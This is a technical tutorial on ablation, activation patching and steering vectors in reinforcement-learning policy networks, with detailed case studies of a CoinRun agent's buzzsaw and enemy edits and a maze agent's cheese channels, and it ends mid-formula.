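# Ablation and activation patching in reinforcement-learning policy networks

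## Policy networks and the ways to replace their activations

A policy network is a neural network that turns an agent's observation into probabilities over the agent's possible actions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights until its actions earn reward, and no engineer decides what each part should compute. To find out what the parts do, researchers run the trained network, overwrite some of the numbers it computes internally, and watch how the agent's behaviour changes. They have done this with agents that run towards a coin in the platform game CoinRun, look for cheese in mazes, play chess, push boxes in the warehouse puzzle Sokoban, or collect keys.

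Activations are the values that a policy network computes during a forward pass, the run from observation to output. Experimenters overwrite them to learn a component's causal role, meaning its effect on behaviour when the network runs normally. But overwriting can push the network off-distribution, into activations or combinations of activations that it never produces on ordinary inputs. Its behaviour in such a state can suggest a causal role that does not exist or conceal one that does, so the reliability of the experiment depends heavily on the replacement value.

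### From observation to action

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, use the standard notation $\pi(a \mid o)$ for a policy: the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$. The last layer gives each action a score, its logit $\ell_a$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{e^{\ell_a}}{\sum_b e^{\ell_b}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for left, right and jump give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

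Agents that take images as input usually process them with convolutional layers. Such a layer slides a filter, a small grid of weights, across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. A rectifier then typically sets negative results to zero. The results for one filter form a two-dimensional map called a channel, and a layer has many channels. Because the filter has the same weights at every position, a high value in the upper right of a channel means that the filter's pattern is roughly in the upper right of the image. The location is approximate because, after several layers, each position in a channel depends on a large patch of the image.

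Many networks, including the maze agent's, also have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, so $y = x + F(x)$. Zeroing $F(x)$ still lets $x$ reach the later layers, but overwriting $y$ removes both terms.

A recurrent network, such as the Sokoban agent's, also carries a hidden state $s_t$ from one time step to the next and updates it with each new observation, $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, o_t)$. The action probabilities depend on $s_t$, and through it on everything the agent has seen so far.

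### Six replacements

Let $h(o)$ be the activation of the chosen component on the current observation $o$, $\tilde h$ the value that replaces it, and $D$ a reference set of $n$ observations. The layers before the component run as usual, and the layers after it compute their activations using $\tilde h$.

| Method | Formula | What it removes | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | $\tilde h = 0$ | everything the component carried, including its usual level | nothing of the component |
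| Mean ablation | $\tilde h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{o' \in D} h(o')$ | what varies across $D$ | what is constant across $D$ |
| Resample ablation | $\tilde h = h(o')$, with $o'$ a random draw from $D$ | what is particular to the current observation | what is constant across $D$, plus the particulars of $o'$ |
| Activation patching | $\tilde h = h(o^*)$, with $o^*$ a deliberate choice | whatever distinguishes $o$ from $o^*$ | whatever the two share |
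| Clamping | $\tilde h = c$ | all dependence on the observation | the experimenter's number |
| Steering-vector addition | $\tilde h = h(o) + \alpha v$, with $v = h(o^+) - h(o^-)$ | nothing directly | the original activation, shifted |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists resample ablation as another name for patching. The operation is the same, but the choice of replacement input determines what it tests. Taking the replacement activation from a random input shows what happens when the component's activation no longer depends on the current input. If the input is instead chosen to differ from the current one in a single respect, the patch tests whether the component carries information about that difference. The paper gives the example of patching a language model between prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre, which finds the parts that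 handle the landmark but not those that handle English.

Zero and mean ablation are clamping with particular constants. Zero is the odder choice because, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. The mean at least keeps the component at a typical level. However, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation both preserve whatever is constant across the reference set. If every observation in $D$ has an enemy on screen, the mean can preserve the enemy's presence and lose only its position. It would then be inaccurate to report that "removing enemy information" had no effect, because the ablation removed only the position.

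The "mean" of a convolutional channel is ambiguous. The experimenter can average each position separately over the reference set, which gives a map, or average over all positions and observations together, which gives one number to write at every position. For example, a channel of 2 by 2 positions might show 8 where an object is and 0 elsewhere. If the object is in the top right in three of four reference observations and in the bottom left in the other, the per-position mean is 6 in the top right, 2 in the bottom left and 0 in the other two positions, so it is still highest in the top right. The whole-map mean is 2 everywhere, which erases the location and keeps only the overall level. Neither map occurs naturally, because this channel shows only 8 or 0 at any position.

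Replacing an activation with its average does not guarantee a normal network state. In convolutional image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing activations was significantly less damaging than replacing them with the per-position mean. A plausible reason is that rectified maps are already zero over much of their area, so zero is a more ordinary value there than a small positive mean.

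*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) splits the damage measured in an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm from false information that the new value inserts, either because the network treats the input as a different one, or because the new value contradicts the rest of the network and makes later activations incoherent. Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage. Any constant deletes all the input's information from the component, so any extra damage from another ablation must be spoofing. For the median component on a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, a small language model, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage of zeroing, 17.7% of the damage of resampling and 33.0% of the damage of using the mean. By this measure, about nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation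 effect did not come from lost information. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for a game agent, but the distinction between deletion and spoofing still applies.

Resampling can perform poorly even though every value it inserts is one the network really produces. The result depends a good deal on which inputs those values come from. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B. Accuracy at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 60% to 50% with means, to 48% with zeros, and to between 18% and 27% with resampled values. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens and text generated by another model, which are strange inputs for many purposes.

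Steering is the only method in the table that doesn't overwrite the original activation. It adds an offset scaled by $\alpha$, so later layers can still respond to the original activation when $\alpha$ is small. When $\alpha$ is large, the offset dominates the sum, which can fall outside the activation's natural range as easily as a zero can.

### A unit that runs from 4 to 6

A made-up example shows both kinds of wrong conclusion. Suppose a unit takes values between 4 and 6 on every natural input, with a mean of 5, and passes its value to two later units. One fires only when the value is below 2, and when it fires, the agent turns left. The other fires when the value is above 4.5, and when it fires, the agent jumps. On the test observation, the first unit's value is 5.2.

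| Replacement | Value | Left-turn unit | Jump unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.2 | off | on |
| Mean ablation | 5 | off | on |
| Patch from an input with value 4.2 | 4.2 | off | off |
| Zero ablation | 0 | on | off |

Zeroing the first unit makes the agent turn left, but only because zero is outside that unit's normal range. No natural input takes its value below 4, so in normal operation the left-turn unit never fires and changes in the first unit don't affect turning. The result therefore doesn't show that the first unit normally controls left turns, by suppressing them or otherwise. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes that where zero is a highly unusual value, it can convey a strong idiosyncratic signal to later parts of the network.

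The zeroing result correctly shows that the first unit holds left turns off, in the sense that the left-turn unit would fire if the first unit were inactive. But this is the wrong explanation for why the agent turns left on some occasions and not on others, which is usually what people want to know.

Mean ablation makes the opposite error, hiding an effect the unit does have. The unit controls jumping, since whether the agent jumps depends on which side of 4.5 the unit's natural value falls. But the mean, 5, is so close to the test value that the agent still jumps, and the unit appears to do nothing. A resampled value of 4.9 or 5.8 would mislead in the same way. Only the patch from a suitable input shows the unit's role without side effects. Zeroing also shows it but adds the spurious left turn, and an experimenter who sees only the agent's movements cannot separate the two effects.

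Researchers can measure how far a state lies from natural ones, but checking one unit at a time can miss unnatural combinations. Suppose two units always agree, both at 4 or both at 6. Resampling one of them can leave one at 4 and the other at 6. Each value is normal, but the pair never occurs naturally. Li and Janson describe this kind of contradiction as a form of spoofing.

### Compensation by other components

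A component's role can also stay hidden because another component does the same job when the first is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this with logic gates. In an OR gate, either A or B is enough to produce the behaviour. Replacing A alone with its value from an input where the behaviour is absent changes nothing, because B still produces the behaviour, and the same holds for replacing B alone. But copying A from an input with the behaviour into a run without it makes the behaviour appear. In an AND gate, the behaviour needs both components, so breaking either one removes it and restoring only one does not bring it back. The first direction of patching tests whether a component is necessary and the second tests whether it is sufficient, so a null result in one direction does not settle the other.

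This can happen even when redundancy is only partial. Suppose "right" leads "left" by 1 and two components contribute 0.5 each. Zeroing one leaves a lead of 0.5, and the agent still goes right. Patching in a contribution of −1 from an input where the agent goes left changes the lead to −0.5, and the agent goes left. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealized model, there are cases where each patch alone flips a decision and no ablation alone does.

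Researchers first reported active compensation in language models. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues resampled one attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and found that a later attention layer increased its own contribution to the predicted word. The model had been trained without dropout, which switches units off at random during training and would have been an obvious reason for backups to form. Heimersheim and Nanda put this compensation at about 0.7 of the lost effect, so the original component's measured effect is much smaller but still visible.

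Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, later ablated single attention heads across several model families on the full training distribution. Compensation was imperfect on average, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give a strong example, again for name completion in GPT-2 small. The logit for the correct name is 2.57 higher than the logit for the competing name. Removing the three heads that mainly write the correct name changes this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. The effect of removing all eleven heads together is 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects.

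Is "backup" the right word? Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. In their account some later components push against the main one all the time. Take away the main component's signal and the opposition shrinks too, which from outside looks like repair. They place each replacement on a scale $\lambda$, where +1 is the component's normal value, −1 its value on a matched input with the opposite answer, and 0 the midpoint. A later component's contribution then follows a straight line,

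$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

with a negative slope $\gamma$ for a component that works as a counterweight. Of 81 later components they examined in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

The scale is useful even to someone who doubts the theory. For a matched pair where the toy unit takes 6 on one input and 4 on the other, zeroing it on the first input moves it to $\lambda = -5$, while substituting its value from the opposite input would only move it to −1. Ahmad and colleagues claim a linear relationship only between −1 and +1, so zero ablation here falls well outside the range where anyone has shown that relationship to hold. Their evidence is also limited to one true-or-false task and seven attention heads in the name-completion circuit, and it fits poorly with Gong and colleagues' account of dormant backups. On either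 account, though, a single ablation understates what the component did.

The evidence on reinforcement-learning policies is more limited. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) zeroed groups of neighbouring units in networks that control simulated carts and pendulums. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, zeroing up to half of the first layer generally made no difference. In other tasks, some ablations even raised the return, the total reward over an episode. Where ablation had no effect, they suggest that either the units were never needed or other units carried the same information. Their experiment does not show which explanation is right. Removing units jointly could, but *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) points out that there are so many pairs and larger groups that testing them soon takes a lot of computation.

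### One decision and a whole episode

Unlike an image classifier's output, an agent's action changes the network's next input. If an edit changes one step in a maze, the edited agent stands on a different square from the unedited one, and the two networks receive different inputs from then on.

Small effects add up over many steps. If an edit has an independent 1% chance of changing the action at each step, the chance of at least one changed action in 50 steps is $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$. At 5% per step, it is about 92%. How much a changed action matters depends on whether the agent can recover from it. An agent can correct a wrong step in an open room, but it can't undo pushing a Sokoban box into a corner.

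There are accordingly two quantities to measure. At a single decision, the experimenter feeds the same observation to the original policy $\pi$ and the edited policy $\tilde\pi$ and takes the difference for some action:

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid o) - \pi(a \mid o)$$

Over a rollout, a full episode in which the agent's own actions determine what it observes, the difference is in expected return $G$ (or success rate):

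$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[G] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G]$$

The single-decision measure isolates the component's effect on the agent's choice of action, but it covers only the observations someone picked. The rollout measure shows whether that effect matters to the agent's performance, but it mixes the edit's direct effect with the later effects of the agent reaching different states.

The choice of metric matters even for a single decision. With the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, lowering the top logit to 1.1 cuts the probability of going left from 67% to 45%, but left is still the most likely action, so a count of changed top actions would miss the effect. Such a count can also include changes that reveal little about what the network represents. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that skipping one block of a language-model agent's network changed its action in up to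 29.2% of cases. Copying in the internal state from a run with a different preferred action changed the action in 25.0% of cases, and in 20.8% it changed to the action that the copied state predicted. The copying result is much better evidence about what information the state carries, because skipping a block predicts no particular new action, so any change counted.

Rollouts also add noise. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a policy that turns camera images and an instruction into robot motions. Two runs of the same unedited policy had different outcomes, success or failure, in 7 to 11% of episodes because of tiny differences in how the graphics processor orders its sums. They therefore compared each edited run with a baseline from the same execution. The success rate was 2.8 percentage points higher over 250 episodes when they zeroed what the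 first and last of the policy's 50 action tokens contribute through attention, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +8.3. This result is compatible with no effect or a modest effect in either direction.

The distinction also affects how one builds a steering vector. Poupart and colleagues trained a network without memory on a small grid with two routes to a goal. They tested the obvious vector, which is the mean activation on upper-route episodes minus the mean on lower-route episodes. Both kinds of episode present the same observation at the fork, so a network without memory has identical activations there, and the vector reflects only the squares the agent reaches after choosing. With this vector added, the agent took the upper route 41% of the time, compared with 43% without it. A vector built from the gradient of the action probabilities, which does differ at the fork, raised the rate to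 82%.

In a recurrent network, an edit can affect later steps through the network's memory, even if it doesn't change the environment. For example, if the memory is a single number that keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its value at each step, $s_t = \rho s_{t-1} + o_t$, then an edit of size $\delta$ becomes $\rho^k\delta$ after $k$ steps. After five steps, 3% of the edit is left with $\rho = 0.5$ and 59% with $\rho = 0.9$, while with $\rho = 1$ it never fades. In real recurrent networks, the fraction kept depends on the input, so the same edit may vanish in one situation and persist in another. If an edit fades before the decision it was meant to affect, a memory that the network does use will look useless. Repeating the edit at every step avoids this problem, but it also stops the component from storing anything new, so it tests a different claim.

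## Blinding a CoinRun agent to single objects

Almost any damage to a game agent's network lowers its score, so a lower score after an edit is weak evidence of what the edited part did. To get around this problem in *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) edited a CoinRun agent to stop it from detecting one kind of hazard, then counted how often each kind of hazard killed it.

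### The game and the network

A CoinRun level scrolls sideways and ends with a coin, which gives the only reward. The agent has to dodge stationary buzzsaws, enemies that walk left and right, and lava at the bottom of chasms. The game generates every level at random, so memorising a route doesn't help.

The network has no hidden state and receives a single colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. A still image doesn't show motion, so the game paints the agent's velocity into the top-left corner as two grey squares. Five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones turn the image into nine action logits and a value estimate, which is roughly the predicted chance of reaching the coin. Hilton and colleagues trained the network for about 2 billion time steps.

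They also removed the skip connections from the design they started with. Information about the image therefore has to pass through every layer in order, so anything deleted at one layer cannot reach the later ones.

### Finding a direction for each object

Hilton and colleagues worked on the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels, because features in the other layers were much harder to interpret. They first measured how much each activation in this layer contributed to the value estimate, using a method called integrated gradients. Let $A$ be the layer's activations on some image and $F$ the part of the network that computes the value estimate from them. The contributions are

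$$A \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A)\, d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In words, the method scales the whole layer up from zero to its actual activations, averages how sensitive the value estimate is to each activation along the way, and multiplies by the activation. If the estimate falls by 0.05 for each unit of activation in a buzzsaw channel, and that channel has an activation of 2 somewhere, the contribution there is −0.1. All the contributions together add up to $F(A) - F(0)$.

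They computed these contributions for a few thousand images from the agent's play and compressed them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few non-negative patterns. Contributions can be negative, so they split the positive and negative parts first. Each pattern is a direction $v$, a list of 32 weights, one per channel. To label a direction, they looked at the image patches where it was most active. These patches showed buzzsaws for one direction, coins for another, and enemies moving left for a third. Most directions put nearly all their weight on a single channel.

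These labels came from the value estimate, which isn't used to choose actions after training. The policy and the value estimate share every layer except the last, but jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, point out that the two can diverge. A direction that lowers the value estimate near a buzzsaw might not affect whether the agent jumps. Editing the network and letting the agent play tests whether the direction affects its actions.

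### Removing a direction through the weights

At each position in the layer, the activations form a vector $a$ of 32 numbers. The edit removes the part of $a$ that lies along $v$, which is the same as multiplying $a$ by the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

Hilton and colleagues multiplied the next convolutional layer's weights by $P$ once, instead of intervening on the activations during play. This has the same effect as removing the direction from the activations before the original weights act on them, and it applies at every position in every frame of the episode.

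If $v$ picks out exactly one channel, $P$ sets that channel to zero and leaves the other 31 unchanged, which is zero ablation of one channel carried out through the weights. The real directions only come close to a single channel, so the edit also changes other channels. For example, with two channels, $v = (1, 0.1)$ and $a = (5, 2)$, the edited activations are about $(-0.15, 1.49)$. The second channel has lost about a quarter of its value, and the first is slightly negative, which a rectified layer never produces.

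The spillage grows with the overlap between features. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives the general rule that if two features have unit-length directions with dot product $\rho$, removing one leaves a fraction $1 - \rho^2$ of the other's squared length. That fraction is 99% for $\rho = 0.1$ and 51% for $\rho = 0.7$. Directions that lie almost entirely on different channels have a small $\rho$, so a buzzsaw edit should do little direct harm to the enemy features.

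As in other rectified channels, zero is probably an ordinary activation here, at least wherever there is no buzzsaw. The published evidence for this is thin. Hilton and colleagues report that setting the whole layer to zero gives a value estimate of the same order of magnitude as the average one, but this result doesn't cover the agent's actions or the effect of zeroing a single channel.

A channel can also respond to things other than the object it is named for. The coin direction responds to the velocity square in the corner when the agent runs right at full speed, so deleting that direction would probably also remove some information about speed. The buzzsaw direction can respond to the wrong object too. In one frame, the value estimate dropped from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network had misclassified the agent, crouching against a mottled background, as a buzzsaw.

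### Failures by cause

Hilton and colleagues ran each network on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by the object the agent had hit. The last row of the table is a control in which they left the network unchanged and made the buzzsaws invisible.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other | All failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.73% |
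| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% | 13.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% | 6.09% |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 32.35% |

After the buzzsaw edit, buzzsaw failures rose from 37 levels to 1,276, while all other failures together fell from 36 to 29. This breakdown is stronger evidence that the edit blinded the agent to buzzsaws than the total failure rate of 13.05%. An edit that disrupted the timing of jumps or the reading of velocity could produce the same total, but it should also make the agent hit other things more often. If the buzzsaw edit had increased every kind of failure in its original proportion, about 6.6% of levels would have ended at a buzzsaw, 5.0% at an enemy and 1.4% for other reasons.

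The enemy edit raised collisions with left-moving enemies from 16 levels to 469, while buzzsaw failures barely changed, at 36 against 37. This is evidence against the idea that any damage to the network might show up first as buzzsaw failures because buzzsaws are the hardest thing in the game and already caused half of the original agent's failures. General damage is also unlikely to explain why two edits of the same kind in the same layer had different effects, each matching a label chosen before the test.

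The evidence that the buzzsaw edit left everything else intact is limited by small counts. The change in other failures was −7 levels in 10,000, with a 95% interval from about −23 to +9 if the two runs are treated as independent samples. The comparison is also biased towards finding no side effects, because an agent that dies on a buzzsaw can't hit an enemy later in the same level. This bias probably explains why other failures fell from 36 levels to 15 in the invisible-buzzsaw row, even though the network was unedited. The bias should be modest for the edited agent, since only 13% of its levels ended at a buzzsaw. A large side effect on survival is unlikely, but failure counts don't show whether the edited agent hesitates more or takes longer to finish.

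After the enemy edit, the agent collided with right-moving enemies in 97 levels, up from 12, a far larger rise than chance would produce. Hilton and colleagues nevertheless describe the edits as having "no statistically measurable effects on the agent's other abilities", and note that enemies can change direction. Presumably they mean that the agent ignores an enemy walking left, which then turns round and hits it. That may well be right, but the breakdown doesn't test it. The deleted direction could also help the agent detect right-moving enemies, which have the same sprites and white trails as left-moving ones. Checking whether each enemy had turned shortly before the collision would help to distinguish the two explanations. The result is stronger evidence that the direction is specific to enemies than that it is specific to left-moving enemies.

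### An edited network and an invisible buzzsaw

The edit made the agent only partly blind to buzzsaws. In a control where buzzsaws were invisible, the original agent hit one in 32.20% of levels. The edited agent hit one in 12.76%. On a scale that puts the original agent at 0% and the agent facing invisible buzzsaws at 100%, the edit achieved about 39% blindness. Hilton and colleagues briefly tried repeating the procedure, but could not get past roughly 50% without harming the agent's other abilities.

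They conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Because the network has no skip connections, the remaining information about buzzsaws must pass through the same layer, in directions other than the one they removed. Neither luck nor a general habit of jumping can explain the gap, because both would help just as much against invisible buzzsaws.

The edit might instead have changed how the agent moves in general, for instance by making it jump more often, so that it clears some buzzsaws without detecting them. Running the edited network on levels with invisible buzzsaws would settle this, but the published results don't include that test. A failure rate near 32% would mean that the edited agent's remaining success depends on seeing the buzzsaws, while a rate near 13% would mean that it doesn't. I think Hilton and colleagues' explanation is more likely, because the other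 failures changed so little.

Deleting a direction can leave the information it carried available elsewhere in a network, and this also happens outside game agents. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes a similar edit to a network trained on astronomical data. Before the edit, a linear readout of one layer explained about 90% of the variation in a measure of spatial extent, and afterwards it explained none. One attention step later, the measure was again almost as readable as in the unedited network. However, that edit only guaranteed removal from the average over positions, whereas the CoinRun edit acts at every position.

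The two kinds of blindness also put the network in different states. When the buzzsaw is invisible, every channel responds to an image without one. After the edit, the buzzsaw channel is zero while other channels still respond to the buzzsaw's pixels, a kind of contradiction that Li and Janson count as spoofing. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) criticizes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a game agent's output, on related grounds. Many saliency methods alter the image in ways that the game could never produce. Making an object invisible inside the game largely avoids that problem, but it tests the whole network's dependence on the object, so it can't locate the channel responsible.

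A natural version of the control also occurs in ordinary play. In one failure that Hilton and colleagues examined, a passing enemy briefly covered a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. With no memory of the buzzsaw, the agent drifted too far right and hit it soon after it reappeared.

The distinction matters again for the maze agent, which seems blind to cheese after a different kind of edit.

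### Later work

The buzzsaw result became better known than the enemy edit. The summary in Alignment Newsletter's *Prioritizing research on AI existential safety* presents it as quantitative support for the feature's label, on the grounds that only buzzsaw failures rose, and omits the enemy edit.

jbkjr and Langosco applied the same interpretability tools to levels with the coin in random places. They did not repeat the edits, but what they found bears on the labels. The single clean coin direction was gone. Several directions now responded to coins, some of them along with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and coins generally no longer raised the value estimate. In a comment on the post, Hilton pointed out that the modified levels came from a slightly different version of CoinRun, without the velocity squares, so more had changed than the coin's position. He also warned that labelling a direction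 by its most extreme examples can mislead. One direction's top examples all contained buzzsaws, though it often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw on them. A label like "buzzsaw" therefore holds for the levels on which someone established it, and a new set of levels needs a new check.

The closest thing to a follow-up to this edit is *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft about a CoinRun agent with a hidden state. Whenever the hidden state moved in the direction associated with buzzsaws, the experimenters moved it in the direction associated with boxes instead. Boxes are safe to land on, and the agent reportedly began jumping onto buzzsaws much more often. In principle this is a more specific test than deletion, because the agent should make a particular new mistake, jumping onto buzzsaws, as well as fail to dodge them. But the draft has a placeholder where its statistics should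 be, so it is weak evidence for now.

Single-channel edits may also work less well on other agents. Hilton and colleagues found that interpretable features depended on varied training. Two researchers rated between 4% and 53% of features as interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, against 70% to 96% in networks trained on 100,000. The researchers knew roughly what trend to expect, and the ratings were subjective, but the difference is large. Varied training may not be enough. The key-collecting agent in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* has the same reduced five-layer design, but its channels did not specialise in particular objects.

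## Zeroing and resampling the cheese channels of a maze agent

Deleting a feature can show that an agent needs it, as the CoinRun edit did for buzzsaws, but not how the agent would use different information in its place. Resampling can show this. If a channel encodes an object's location, experimenters can replace its activations with those from a level where the object is somewhere else, and see whether the agent acts as if the object had moved.

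In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran this test on an agent that looks for cheese in mazes. An earlier blog post with the same title, by Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), also describes a simpler experiment in which they set one channel to zero.

### An agent trained with the cheese in one corner

Langosco and colleagues trained the agent to study goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent competently pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend. A mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze and gets a reward of 10 when it reaches the cheese, which ends the episode. In training, the cheese was always on a random free square in the top-right 5×5 corner, so heading for that corner worked almost as well as looking for the cheese. In testing, it could be anywhere. The agent trained on 100,000 random mazes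 for 200 million time steps. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen such agents, with corners from 1×1 to 15×15, and Mini and colleagues mainly studied the 5×5 one.

The network has no hidden state and takes as input a 64-by-64-pixel colour image of the whole maze. Its 15 convolutional layers form three blocks of five. Each block starts with a convolution and a pooling step, which halves the width and height of the maps, and continues with two residual blocks. A residual block applies a rectifier, a convolution, another rectifier and another convolution, then adds its input to the result through a skip connection. Fully connected layers at the end produce the action logits. There are 15 logits because Langosco and colleagues used the same design for every game. In a maze, many of the outputs have the same effect, so the experimenters add their probabilities to get five actions: up, down,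 left, right and standing still.

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner are the same until a fork, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They collected 5,239 test episodes with a decision square and with the cheese outside the 5×5 corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

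A regression on three distances predicted the agent's choice between the cheese and the corner with 82.4% accuracy, against 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the top-right corner or to the decision square. Straight-line distance from the decision square improved the prediction even when the regression included the number of steps. Straight-line distance would not affect an agent that only minimized the steps to the cheese, so the cheese's position in the image seems to matter in its own right.

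### Eleven channels chosen by eye

Mini and colleagues studied the output of the first residual block in the second of the network's three large blocks, about halfway through the network. This layer has 128 channels of 16 by 16 cells, or 32,768 activations. Grietzer started with the channels that changed when he removed the cheese from a maze and noticed that channel 55 was positive at the cheese and negative elsewhere. The team then moved the cheese around in a maze editor and watched the channels update. In eleven channels (7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113), the positive values visibly followed the cheese.

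Choosing channels by eye is quick, but without a stated threshold, readers can't tell how many others nearly qualified. A visible peak also doesn't establish that later layers use it. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, inspected an intermediate convolutional layer of a maze agent from the same family. Several channels highlighted the area around the mouse, but none singled out the cheese. They suggest that the network may only identify the cheese in deeper layers. This differs from the earlier observation, but both could be right if the two teams looked at different layers, since what a visual search finds depends on the layer inspected.

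### Zeroing channel 55

Grietzer set channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes and compared the agent's behaviour with and without the edit, using maps with an arrow on every free square. Each arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus the probability of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus the probability of moving down. Turner and colleagues report that zeroing the channel "reliably but subtly" weakened the agent's pursuit of cheese and had no other effects on its behaviour.

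These maps can miss some changes. Suppose that left and right each have a probability of 40% and standing still has 20%. If an edit changes these to 10%, 10% and 80%, the arrow has zero length both before and after, even though the mouse now mostly stands still. Turner and colleagues also give no figures for the zeroing experiment and don't compare it with zeroing another channel, so the lack of other effects is a first impression. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* later describes the cheese channels as ones that could be "selectively ablated", but a visual check of one channel can't support a claim that strong.

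The subtle effect could mean that channel 55 matters little, or that the other ten cheese channels make up for most of its loss, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's OR gate. Zeroing all eleven channels together would help distinguish these explanations.

### What each replacement does to the channel

Channel 55 is typically about 0.6 at the cheese and about −0.2 elsewhere. The calculation below uses these rounded values to illustrate what each replacement changes, and is not an experimental result. It assumes that the cheese raises only one of the 256 cells, but in the real network, cheese in the middle of the image can influence up to 100 cells at this layer.

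Zeroing the channel lowers the peak by 0.6, as intended, but it also raises each of the other 255 cells by 0.2. Those increases total 51, which is 85 times the drop at the peak.

This rise reaches the later layers only through the skip connection of the next residual block, which computes $y = x + F(x)$. $F$ begins with a rectifier, which turns −0.2 into 0, so $F$ receives the same background with or without the edit and loses only the peak. The skip connection adds $x$ itself, so it carries the rise of 0.2 to the convolution at the start of the third large block. There the rise adds 0.2 times the sum of a filter's weights for channel 55 to the filter's output at nearly every position. If those weights sum to 0.5, the output increases by 0.1 at these positions, including those far from any cheese.

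A map that is zero everywhere is probably off-distribution, even though zero is within each cell's normal range of −0.2 to 0.6. A maze without cheese should give about −0.2 everywhere, so a flat map of −0.2 would better represent missing cheese for this channel.

Mean ablation comes closer to this, but the result depends on the reference mazes. In a full-size maze of 25 by 25 squares, the 5×5 training corner covers about ten cells of the channel. If the cheese is equally often in each of them, the per-position mean there is

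$$\frac{0.6 + 9 \times (-0.2)}{10} = -0.12$$

This leaves a faint bump in the top-right corner, where the value is −0.12, or 0.08 above the background. The rectifier removes the bump because the value is negative, but the skip connection carries it past the rectifier. A mean over test mazes, where the cheese can be anywhere, is nearly flat at about −0.197.

The table shows the same calculation for a test maze with cheese outside the training corner. In the last row, the cheese in the source maze is also outside that corner.

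| Replacement for channel 55 | At the cheese | In the training corner | Elsewhere | What the rectifier lets through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | a peak at the cheese |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Per-position mean over training mazes | −0.2 | −0.12 | −0.2 | nothing |
| Resample, cheese in the same place | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | a peak at the cheese |
| Resample, cheese elsewhere | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2, but 0.6 at the other maze's cheese | a peak in the wrong place |

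After the rectifier, zeroing and mean ablation have the same effect of deleting the peak. Resampling from a maze with the cheese elsewhere also adds a peak in the wrong place. Li and Janson would count this false peak as spoofing, but here it is the purpose of the experiment because it lets us predict a particular change in behaviour.

### Resampling with the cheese held fixed or moved

Mini and colleagues based their test on causal scrubbing, a method by Chan and colleagues for checking claims about what part of a network computes. If the part's effect on behaviour depends on only a few features of the input, then randomising all the other features should make no difference. For the maze agent, the hypothesis is

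$$\pi(\cdot \mid o) = G\big(f(c),\, g(o)\big)$$

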